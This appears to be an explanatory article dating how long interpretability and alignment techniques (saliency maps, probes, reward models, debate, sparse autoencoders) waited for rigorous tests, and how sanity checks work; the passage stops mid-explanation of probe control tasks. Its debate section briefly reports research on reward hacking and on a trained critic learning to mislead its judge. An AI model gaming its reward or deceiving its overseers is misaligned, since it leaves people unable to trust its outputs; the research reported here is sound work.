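# How Long AI Safety Techniques Wait for Rigorous Tests

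## The five techniques and what counts as a rigorous test

AI safety techniques are methods for finding out what an AI system has learned, or for shaping what it learns, so that people can rely on it. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically. Nobody can tell what a network will do by reading its weights, so researchers developed these techniques. Several came into wide use years before anyone ran an experiment that could have shown them to fail. A technique's validation lag is the time from its publication, or from its adoption by others, to the first such experiment.

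Five techniques have histories long enough to measure. Saliency maps, feature visualization and probes are used to inspect neural networks. Reward models are used to train chatbots, and debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Sparse autoencoders are much newer and are included for comparison.

### What the techniques do

A saliency map is an image, the same size as a given photograph, that is bright at the pixels said to have driven a trained image classifier's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed such maps from derivatives. The network produces a score for each class, such as "dog". The derivative of that score with respect to a pixel measures how much the score changes when the pixel changes slightly, and its absolute value sets the pixel's brightness on the map. A single backward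 pass through the network produces the whole map. They claimed that the map ranks pixels by their influence on the score.

Later methods were designed to produce better pictures. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, and recommended it for producing sharper images than earlier methods. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) instead used the last convolutional layer, where a network has already combined pixels into larger parts of objects. The method weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score, adds them up and keeps the positive part. This gives a coarse heat map that differs by class, so "cat" and "dog" highlight different parts of a photograph containing both. Multiplying it by the guided backpropagation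 picture gives a sharp version, Guided Grad-CAM. The paper also made a stronger claim than *Striving for Simplicity* had, describing its maps as more faithful to the underlying model than existing ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) described some saliency methods as widely deployed and cited a medical use, a pipeline that included guided backpropagation and detected shadows in ultrasound scans.

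Feature visualization generates an image from scratch that strongly activates one unit of a network, which can be a single artificial neuron or a group of them. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, treated this as an optimization problem, finding the input x that maximizes the unit's activation h(x) while the overall magnitude of x stays fixed. They started from random pixels and changed the image in small steps that raised the activation until it stopped rising. Their networks handled only handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, obtained vivid images from GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier. To reduce the high-frequency noise that an unconstrained search produces, they randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image between steps and changed its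 mathematical representation.

They also claimed that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes", which a search through existing photographs cannot do. They added that feature visualization would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. Google Research's public announcement, *Feature Visualization* (2017), was less guarded and described visualizing what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects. The next spring, Google's *the building blocks of interpretability* (2018) announced Lucid, a free software library with notebooks that reproduced the pictures at the click of a button. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the "Circuits" research programme back to this work. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) lists applications in neuroscience, along with proposals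 to use the images for debugging and auditing models.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to guess some property of the input from one layer's activations, the numbers that layer passes to the next. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted one linear classifier per layer without changing the network, and used each classifier's error rate to measure how easily a linear rule could recover the answer at that depth. In ResNet-50, another photograph classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. Alain and Bengio offered probes as a general tool for understanding networks and diagnosing faulty ones. Language researchers took up probing on a large scale. Barez and colleagues place its heyday between 2016 and 2019, when many papers tested whether a layer's activations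 contained information about syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length.

Reward models are part of the machinery of training. A reward model takes in an AI system's behaviour and gives out a score, which then serves as the target for further training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but cannot easily specify, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed a person two video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted the reward model so that the predicted chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B was

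exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)),

where R is the model's reward summed over the clip. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which a difference in points predicts who wins. The system trained on the predicted reward while fresh comparisons kept arriving. Christiano and colleagues claimed that this could solve complex tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and that about an hour of a person's time was enough for new behaviours like the backflip.

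Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as this kind of training is called, moved from games to products within five years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on human comparisons of its answers, some of them to prompts that users had submitted to earlier versions. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude followed. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) called RLHF a "necessary but opaque tool" behind both and found relatively little work on evaluating the reward models themselves.

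Debate is meant to extend human feedback to tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents against each other in a game where they take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The theoretical case is an analogy with complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can alone settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, which experts believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues stated that the analogy doesn't settle whether debate would work in practice, which depends on facts about human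 judges and the tasks people would want done.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to address a problem that Olah and colleagues met in 2017, when they found a unit that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. This suggested to them that a single neuron may be the wrong thing to interpret. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a very large stock, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. The idea draws on decades of work on sparse coding. Its use on large language models grew rapidly in 2023, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, it worked at the scale of billions of parameters. By then the best-known test of saliency maps was several years old, so SAEs give some indication of whether a newer technique waited as long for a rigorous test.

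### What makes a test rigorous

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph might only be tracing the bird's outline, without depending on anything the network learned. Such a map still looks sensible, and Adebayo and colleagues observed that this kind of visual appeal had often guided the proposal of new methods. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no network or training, and found some of the images strikingly similar.

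A different check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, which erases its learning, and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it cannot have shown what the network learned. This check could have counted against a method, and for some methods it did, whereas looking at the bird could only have reassured the viewer.

A rigorous test is one whose result could have counted against the technique's central claim. It also needs a comparison condition and a stated measure of success. A particularly useful comparison condition is a null baseline, such as a randomized network, from which whatever the technique is said to detect has been removed. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, have begun asking for similar standards. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims.

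A quantitative test is rigorous in this sense only if it measures the central claim. Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs and got 46.4% of the cases wrong. The winner, which unlike the saliency method had been trained on object locations, got 29.9% wrong. The contest had a measure and plenty of comparisons, but it measured whether the maps found the object, while the central claim was about what had influenced the classifier. If a classifier recognized boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water, and the contest would count that as an error.

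The first rigorous test of Grad-CAM is harder to date. To test legibility, Selvaraju and colleagues showed maps to 43 online workers, who had to name which of two objects in a photograph each map depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. To test faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of each image in turn, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with the maps. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Another method could have scored higher, so the test could have refuted the claim that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the others. But the comparison had no null baseline, so nobody could tell how much of the 0.261 correlation came from the photograph alone. Guided Grad-CAM, which scored highest, was among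 the methods that later failed the test with erased learning. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about which test of Grad-CAM was the first rigorous one, and a validation lag means little unless it is reported with the kind of test that ended it.

### Publication, demonstration, adoption, test

Four events in a technique's history are easy to confuse. Even publication, which seems the easiest to date, requires choosing a paper, because most of these ideas had forerunners. Simonyan and colleagues credit a similar use of derivatives to a 2010 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings, and Barez and colleagues list probing studies from 2015. The sensible starting point is the paper that later users built on.

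The first demonstration usually appears in that same paper. It shows that the technique can work under conditions the authors picked. Some of these demonstrations are much stronger than others. Erhan and colleagues checked that nine random starting points led to roughly the same image, and that the image for one unit did not strongly activate the others. They also admitted to having no "objective measure" for comparing their method with two alternatives, and judged by eye that it gave more interesting results. Alain and Bengio found that, on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network already cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. This was close to a null baseline, but they treated it as a sign that random transformations can be useful. The result also means that a low probe error alone is weak evidence that training put the information there.

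Christiano and colleagues' demonstration was the strongest of the group. Atari games and simulated robots have a true score, so they could hide it from the system, train on human comparisons, and compare the result with ordinary training on the true score. For games, that is arguably a rigorous test. But when developers adopted the technique for chatbots, they relied on a different claim, that the reward model tracks human preferences over open-ended text, which has no true score. Until 2024 the usual check was agreement with held-out human comparisons, and Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement among the human raters caps accuracy on those sets at 60 to 70%.

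Adoption is the point at which other researchers or developers start to rely on a technique. Its date is the hardest of the four to determine. A software release like Lucid or a product like ChatGPT has a clear date, but most adoption happens gradually, as the technique appears in the methods sections of other people's papers.

Unlike reward models, debate became a research programme and not a production method. Irving and colleagues demonstrated it with a program as the judge. The program could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it. The researchers proposed experiments with people as future work. Later research included *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which built a formal model of when debate rewards honesty. A long lag in testing reward models means that millions of people used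 systems that relied on a component few had examined, whereas a long lag for debate means that researchers were slow to reach their main question, which may misdirect effort but exposes no users.

### Proposal, critique, improvement

Geirhos and colleagues compare the development of interpretability methods to Hegel's dialectic of thesis, antithesis and synthesis. Someone introduces a method. Often another paper then exposes severe limitations, and eventually an improved method resolves the conflict and starts a new round. Their example is saliency maps, which went from guided backpropagation and its contemporaries, through failed sanity checks in 2018, to newer methods that aim to be more reliable. They thought feature visualization was at an earlier stage because it was widely used but still lacked good sanity checks, which they set out to supply.

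This is a fair description of saliency maps, but as a general law it rests on one worked example, with no count of the methods that never drew a serious critique or never recovered from one. It also leaves out users, who can adopt a method at the first stage and have no particular reason to notice the second.

A critique may not settle the matter either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the weight-randomization test depends on the experimenter's choice of images and task. In a modified version of the test, the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed, so on that evidence the sanity check gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

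## How long each technique waited: the publication record

The length of a validation lag depends on which paper is counted as introducing the technique and which test is counted as the first rigorous one. First public versions give the fairest dates, because conferences add months of delay unrelated to testing. For example, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues posted *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations* in October 2020 and presented it at a conference the following May. They asked people to predict from feature visualizations which photographs would activate a unit. By first versions, the wait for a rigorous test ranges from about sixteen months for sparse autoencoders to more than eleven years for feature visualization, although the wait for feature visualization shrinks to three years if it is measured from a later paper.

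The wait for saliency maps ends with the check with randomized weights, which Adebayo and colleagues published at full length in October 2018. The wait for probes ends with the control task, from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives words arbitrary labels that only the probe itself can learn, so a high score on it suggests that the probe's results on real tasks may reflect its own learning rather than information in the model.

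The wait for a rigorous test of reward models could reasonably end at any of three dates. In September 2020, OpenAI researchers compared people's preferences with the reward model's score as training pushed that score up. Another team measured this relationship systematically in October 2022. In March 2024, the Allen Institute for AI announced *RewardBench*, a public benchmark of paired answers.

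In April 2022, researchers studying debate tested whether reading arguments for opposing answers made human judges more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) trained a large Google model to debate. Comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods appeared in early 2025. A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders with versions whose parts were frozen at random values.

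| Technique | Published | Kind of test | Test published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | December 2013 | Randomized weights | October 2018 | 4 years 10 months |
| Feature visualization, original form | June 2009 | People's predictions, against natural photographs | October 2020 | 11 years 4 months |
| Feature visualization, modern form | November 2017 | The same | October 2020 | 2 years 11 months |
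| Probes | October 2016 | Control tasks | September 2019 | 2 years 11 months |
| Reward models | June 2017 | Human preference as the score rises | September 2020 | 3 years 3 months |
| Reward models | June 2017 | Systematic measurement of over-training | October 2022 | 5 years 4 months |
| Reward models | June 2017 | Benchmark with known better answers | March 2024 | 6 years 9 months |
| Debate | May 2018 | Accuracy of human judges | April 2022 | 3 years 11 months |
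| Debate | May 2018 | Training a large model to debate | August 2026 | 8 years 3 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | Autumn 2023 | Comparison with simpler methods | Early 2025 | About 16 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | Autumn 2023 | Partly random autoencoders | February 2026 | About 2 years 4 months |

The wait for reward models doubles depending on which test is counted. The wait for feature visualization nearly quadruples, from three years to eleven, if it is counted from the 2009 paper instead of the 2017 one. The eleven-year figure is less informative because Borowski and colleagues tested the images that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced in 2017, so strictly speaking they did not test the 2009 method.

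### Saliency maps: anywhere from 21 months to eight years

The wait for saliency maps is counted from the derivative maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Counting from the 2010 paper they credited would make it about eight years. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) located the important regions of a photograph by covering parts of it and watching the classifier's output. It is another possible starting point, but it came out only a month before the Simonyan paper, so using it would hardly change the wait.

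A larger problem is that the term covers several methods that got different results. In October 2018 the plain derivative maps passed the check with randomized weights, while guided backpropagation, which dates from December 2014, failed it. The 4 years and 10 months therefore run from the first appearance of a method that passed to a paper best known for the methods that failed. The methods that failed were tested sooner, after 3 years and 10 months for guided backpropagation and about two years for Guided Grad-CAM.

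The end date also depends on which paper counts as the test. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already tried the check in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that June in *A Note about*, so the test was public by then at the latest, but its results were still disputed. The workshop paper reported that randomized networks produced similar maps across the methods it examined. Sundararajan and Taly traced the result for one of those methods, integrated gradients, to the way the team had measured similarity. The October paper addressed this objection and sorted the methods into those that passed, those that failed and those on which visual inspection and numerical measures disagreed. June is the better end date if the wait ends when the idea became public, and October if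 it ends when a user could have learned which methods to avoid.

Mathematicians might date the first rigorous test to May 2018, when *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) analysed several of these maps on networks with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledged its similar findings about guided backpropagation and described their own contribution as a check that practitioners could run.

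The strongest candidate for an earlier date is *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* by Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), which is almost three years older. They believed that nobody had yet asked how to judge such maps objectively. They divided a photograph into small squares, ranked the squares by their brightness on the map, and replaced them with random noise one at a time, starting with the brightest. If the map correctly shows what mattered, the class score should fall quickly. They replaced 100 squares per photograph, about 16% of its area, and compared the fall in the score with the fall when squares were replaced in random order. They did this for 5,040 photographs from each of three collections.

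The plain derivative maps did worse than random order on one collection but better on another, at least at first, even though the classifier was the same. Samek and colleagues suggested that the first collection differed too much from the photographs used to train the classifier.

This test was rigorous by this report's definition. Simonyan and colleagues had claimed that their maps ranked pixels by influence, and the experiment measured that ranking, had a comparison condition and produced a result that counted against the claim. The lag for derivative maps is therefore 21 months, with two caveats. First, the winning method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which one of the co-authors, Bach, had helped to introduce, although the team argued that the test gave it no artificial advantage. Second, random order is a weak baseline. A map that merely traces the outlines of objects will probably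 beat it, since covering an object usually lowers the score more than covering the sky. The test could therefore detect a bad ranking, but it could not detect that a map ignored what the network had learned. Deconvolution, a close relative of guided backpropagation, clearly beat random order in 2015, yet the 2018 theoretical analysis found that under certain conditions it mostly reconstructs parts of the input image.

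| Method | Noise in ranked squares, September 2015 | Randomized weights, by June 2018 | Randomized weights, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain derivatives (December 2013) | 1 year 9 months | 4 years 6 months | 4 years 10 months |
| Guided backpropagation (December 2014) | Not included | 3 years 6 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Guided Grad-CAM (late 2016) | Not yet published | About 1½ years | About 2 years |

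Histories of the subject tend to include only what is in the last column. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) divides the development of saliency methods into stages and presents the 2018 sanity checks as a fresh perspective that belongs to a second stage, of experiments questioning reliability. It does mention that researchers had been assessing saliency maps throughout the first stage, but a reader who took the stages literally would wrongly conclude that nobody had looked for faults before 2018.

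### Earlier tests of the other techniques

Probes had a null baseline from the start. Besides the experiment with handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network of 32 layers and gave it an artificial problem that a linear rule could solve perfectly from the raw input. The probes' error rose with depth towards 50%, or chance, as the random layers scrambled the signal. It would be generous to count this as a test and put the lag for probes at zero, because the experiment was meant to show what kind of plot to expect, and no claim about a trained network depended on the result.

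Two years later, in September 2018, language researchers used untrained networks as a real comparison. Zhang and Bowman's *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* trained probes on randomly initialized networks. It also described a result from earlier that year, by Conneau and colleagues, in which untrained networks did better than many trained ones at several tasks, including predicting which words a sentence contained. That result weakened the case for treating a probe's success as a sign of learning, and it cuts the lag to under two years.

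Hewitt and Liang addressed a different worry. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, which simply read off a temperature, but Hewitt and Liang thought a probe was more like a craftsperson, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. A control task can show how much a powerful probe learned by itself, which a test on an untrained network cannot. Researchers did not take up the question of whether the network uses the information a probe finds until around 2020 and 2021. A probe can fail on any one of these points and pass on the others, so each has its own lag.

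The 2019 date is disputable too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probing needs controlled baselines but objected to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. Control tasks assign labels to words at random, so the best strategy is pure memorization, which makes the tasks quite unlike natural language. Someone who accepts this objection might credit the 2018 comparisons instead.

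The wait for rigorous tests can also start over when a technique tested in one setting is reused in another under the same name. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies a newer kind of probe, which takes the average activations for two contrasting sets of prompts and uses the difference between them as a detector. The paper reports that work on these probes lacks the discipline about controls that the older literature had developed. The older controls don't transfer directly, since these probes aren't trained on the examples they are scored on.

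Reward models followed a similar pattern. For games there was no lag, because Christiano and colleagues included a rigorous test in their first paper. The three tests in the table all concern written answers. If the lag is instead measured from mass adoption, at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it is negative, because two of those tests came earlier. Developers could have known by then that too much training against a reward model makes answers worse, but they lacked a common way to compare reward models. When Ai2 announced its benchmark in March 2024, it left for future work whether a reward model's score on the benchmark predicts how well the AI system trained with it will perform. That date therefore does not mark the end of the wait for a test of predictive validity.

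The eight-year figure for debate depends on defining the test narrowly. Kenton and colleagues believed they were the first to show that debate training reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy in highly capable models, on tasks the models had not already mastered. They list two earlier efforts, from 2023 and 2024, that trained models to debate about reading passages. Counting those shortens the lag to five or six years. The earlier efforts were mainly tests of whether debate made judges more accurate, whereas Kenton and colleagues tested whether it stopped a model from learning to fool its judge. They also describe a concurrent study, by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to mislead the judge. The four-year figure for human judges also depends on the kind of test. OpenAI researchers had people debate in front of human judges and described the results in February 2020, 21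 months after the original proposal. They used those debates mainly to find and fix weaknesses in the rules, whereas the 2022 study measured the judges' accuracy.

Some testing of sparse autoencoders came before the technique became popular. Korznikov and colleagues cite work from 2022 that built artificial activations out of known features and checked whether an autoencoder could recover them. Those studies typically used a set of features about twice the number of activations, which Korznikov and colleagues considered too easy. Autoencoders for real language models use sets 32 to 256 times as large. A test with known answers was therefore available early, but at a scale where users could learn little from it about the systems they later built.

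### Counting papers instead of techniques

The dates so far come from techniques chosen for their interesting histories. Sampling papers and recording what each one contains would be less selective. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, registered a plan for such a study before collecting the data. Under the plan, two people code each paper in a random sample of at least 30 alignment papers from four research areas, using five yes-or-no markers of good practice. The full study was still in progress in July 2026, but Navaie reported a pilot of ten papers with no second coder.

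None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers that do so is 0 to 27.8%, and Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common. One paper met the marker for transparency, one met the marker for complete reporting, and nine discussed their limitations in more than boilerplate terms.

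Four of the ten papers (40%) reported worst-case or adversarial results. These were the one robustness paper and all three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation, whose topic is making systems misbehave. None of the four RLHF papers or two interpretability papers reported any. The 40% therefore depends on the mix of topics in the sample, and the same pattern would have given 50% if half the papers had been on red-teaming and robustness.

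The finding about independent checks is more informative, but it rests on only ten papers coded by one person, and the confidence interval does not account for coding mistakes. It also does not measure validation lag, because a paper can rarely cite a test of itself that someone else runs two years later. The paper that introduced saliency maps would score zero on this marker, even though other researchers tested its method in 2015 and 2018. The pilot suggests that alignment papers usually appear without outside verification, so any wait begins on the day of publication.

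Navaie also scored eight influential papers, including Christiano and colleagues' paper and the InstructGPT paper, from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. A second coder independently scored three of the papers and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores. The weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. Navaie chose the papers to cover different research areas and presents the exercise as a trial of the scoring system, so the results cannot be generalized to the field.

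The paper also overstates one of its conclusions. It says that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but this was true only of red-teaming and safety evaluation, where two papers averaged 0. The four papers on RLHF averaged 0.75, and the single papers on interpretability and robustness each scored 1, which the scoring rules give for strong internal checks without any outside replication. These scores still fit Navaie's broader complaint that researchers mostly check their own work. The principle on accounting for uncertainty did score zero in every area.

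### Techniques that are missing from the record

The first lags in the table are shorter for newer techniques, but six cases are too few to establish a trend. The lag is eleven years for a technique from 2009, five for one from 2013, three or four for those from 2016 to 2018, and less than two for one from 2023. Much of this pattern would appear even if techniques were being tested no sooner than before. By the end of 2026, a technique from autumn 2023 could have waited three years at most, so any completed lag must be short. The eleven-year lag is for feature visualization, and it disappears if the count starts in 2017.

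Untested techniques are missing from the list of completed waits because they have no end date. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the minimum length of the wait is known but the final length is not. Leaving them out makes the average wait look shorter than it is. If one technique waited three years for its test and another has gone ten years without one, the average wait is at least six and a half years, but the average of completed waits is three.

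Selecting techniques by fame probably has the opposite effect. When a popular method fails a test, the test gets cited and is easy to date, whereas a pass attracts less notice. Plain derivative maps passed in 2018, for example, but few people remember it. Methods that fail quickly also tend to be left out, because hardly anyone has time to adopt them. Researchers often refuted defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, within months of publication, so a list of techniques that people relied on for years would omit most of these defences. It isn't clear which of these biases is larger.

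Medicine has dealt with the same difficulty for longer, and its researchers measure two different delays. The better-known one is the time that research evidence takes to reach routine practice, usually put at about 17 years. Doctors being slow to act on existing evidence is almost the reverse of people using a saliency map before anyone has checked it. The closer parallel is medical reversal, in which a trial contradicts a treatment that doctors already use. Researchers who study reversals can review every trial of an established practice that a journal published over several years, and count both confirmations and contradictions. They can then calculate the share of tested treatments that trials contradict, although treatments that never reach a trial are still left out. A comparable study of AI safety would start with every technique in use in a given year and follow each one, whether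 or not anybody ever tested it.

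## Tests against networks that have learned nothing

In the weight-randomization check for saliency maps, researchers randomized the network under study. They have since applied the same reasoning to probes and sparse autoencoders. For probes, they often left the network unchanged and randomized the labels the probe had to predict. For sparse autoencoders, they randomized parts of the autoencoder.

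### Erasing what an image classifier learned

Adebayo and colleagues ran two kinds of test on the photograph classifier Inception v3 and on smaller networks that recognized handwritten digits or items of clothing. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back until the whole network was random, and redrew the saliency map after each step. They also randomized each layer separately, leaving the rest intact, with similar results.

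In the second test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8. They then trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. A network can do this only by memorizing the images, and on new ones it did no better than guessing. The team compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. As an example, they describe assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been about the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

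The team compared maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two were rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. One of these kept each pixel's sign, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the class, and the other ignored it. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges.

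Plain derivative maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially, so they passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM failed, probably because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class, and a person looking at one would have found it plausible.

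Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method moves in small steps from a blank image to the photograph, adds up the gradients at each step, and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird was still visible in its maps after the team had randomized several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored, but when signs were kept it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A viewer would have thought the map unchanged, even though its signs were now unrelated to the original ones.

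The maps that most resembled the output of an edge detector came from guided backpropagation and its variants. To see how a network can trace edges without training, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small one, which slides a single 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative of its output with respect to a pixel is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉,

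where the w's are the filter's nine weights, and each a is 1 if the filter gave a positive result at the corresponding neighbouring position and 0 if it did not. In a patch of clear sky the filter gives the same result everywhere, so every pixel has the same derivative. At the edge of a wing the pattern of 1s and 0s changes, and the derivative usually changes with it. This holds for random weights as well as trained ones. Whether the same thing happens in deep networks is a conjecture.

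### Objections to the check

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) traced the bird that persisted in the integrated gradients maps to the method's final step. That step multiplies by the input, which copies the photograph's outlines into the map whatever the weights are. When they left it out, the maps looked random once they had randomized three layers, and the SSIM score was about half as high. They also tested a language model that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its word scores changed as soon as randomization began, with or without the multiplication. Each word's score is a sum over many numbers, and the input's own pattern tends to cancel out in the sum. Their averages covered only ten examples, but they suggest that conclusions drawn from photographs may not apply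 to text.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld gave a reason why the result depends on the choice of images. A photograph in the standard collections usually shows one centred object, which determines the label. An untrained network may respond mainly to that object because the photograph contains little else, and the correct map for a trained network highlights it too. The two maps then agree even if the saliency method works perfectly. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained network and the image used to compare the maps.

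They therefore designed tasks for which they knew which part of the image a trained network had to use. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about half the digits and trained a network to tell the damaged digits from the intact ones. On an intact digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one. In a task with several objects, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and used the espresso as the label. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while an untrained network's map covered both objects.

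Yona and Greenfeld presented these comparisons mainly as example images, although the images had known right answers. The results show that guided backpropagation does respond to the network in some cases. They offer little help to someone with an ordinary photograph of a bird, because a network that had learned nothing would give much the same map.

Confounding also leaves a puzzle, because the plain derivative maps did change on the same photographs. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, offered an explanation that is unflattering to derivatives. In deep networks, gradients vary so erratically that they resemble random noise, and SSIM rewards noise. The part of its formula that compares patterns is

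(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C),

where A and B are matching patches of the maps before and after randomization, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the fraction is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that drew fresh static every time would pass with top marks.

They also objected to randomizing layers starting at the output. Until the last step, the lower layers still work, so features they don't respond to still have no effect on the output. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should leave the lake dark whether the layers above are trained or random. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose that two groups with the same number of activations feed into a unit with random weights, and that every activation in one group is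 at least ten times as large as any in the other. A theorem in the paper shows that the chance of the weaker group contributing more to a positive result is at most about 3%. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the team randomized one layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

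These points undermine any claim that the best map is the one that changes most. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when no trained layers remained. Binder and colleagues accept the check's basic principle but recommend using it only to decide whether randomization affects a map at all.

As further evidence, they blurred the 30 regions of the photograph that each map ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain derivatives and integrated gradients. At least four of the paper's six authors had helped to introduce layer-wise relevance propagation. Such tests also favour maps that merely trace objects, so this result does not vindicate guided backpropagation.

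Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, smoothed the noise in each map by averaging over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, and randomized the network from the input upwards. Derivative-based methods did worse than before, and guided backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Unless a lot of noise survived the averaging, noise accounts for roughly a tenth of the original gap.

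Hedström and colleagues also proposed a version of the test that avoids comparing maps. It measures how much a map's entropy, or disorder, increases once the whole network is random. They applied it to ten saliency methods on four combinations of network and image collection, and no method was consistently best.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a map is right, because a method can respond to a network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Adebayo and colleagues recommended their tests for ruling methods out, and described the work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

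### Giving probes an arbitrary task

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to measure how much probes could learn by themselves from the activations of ELMo, a language model whose activations served as input to many other programs.

The real task was to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "the" always as an adjective. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

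accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

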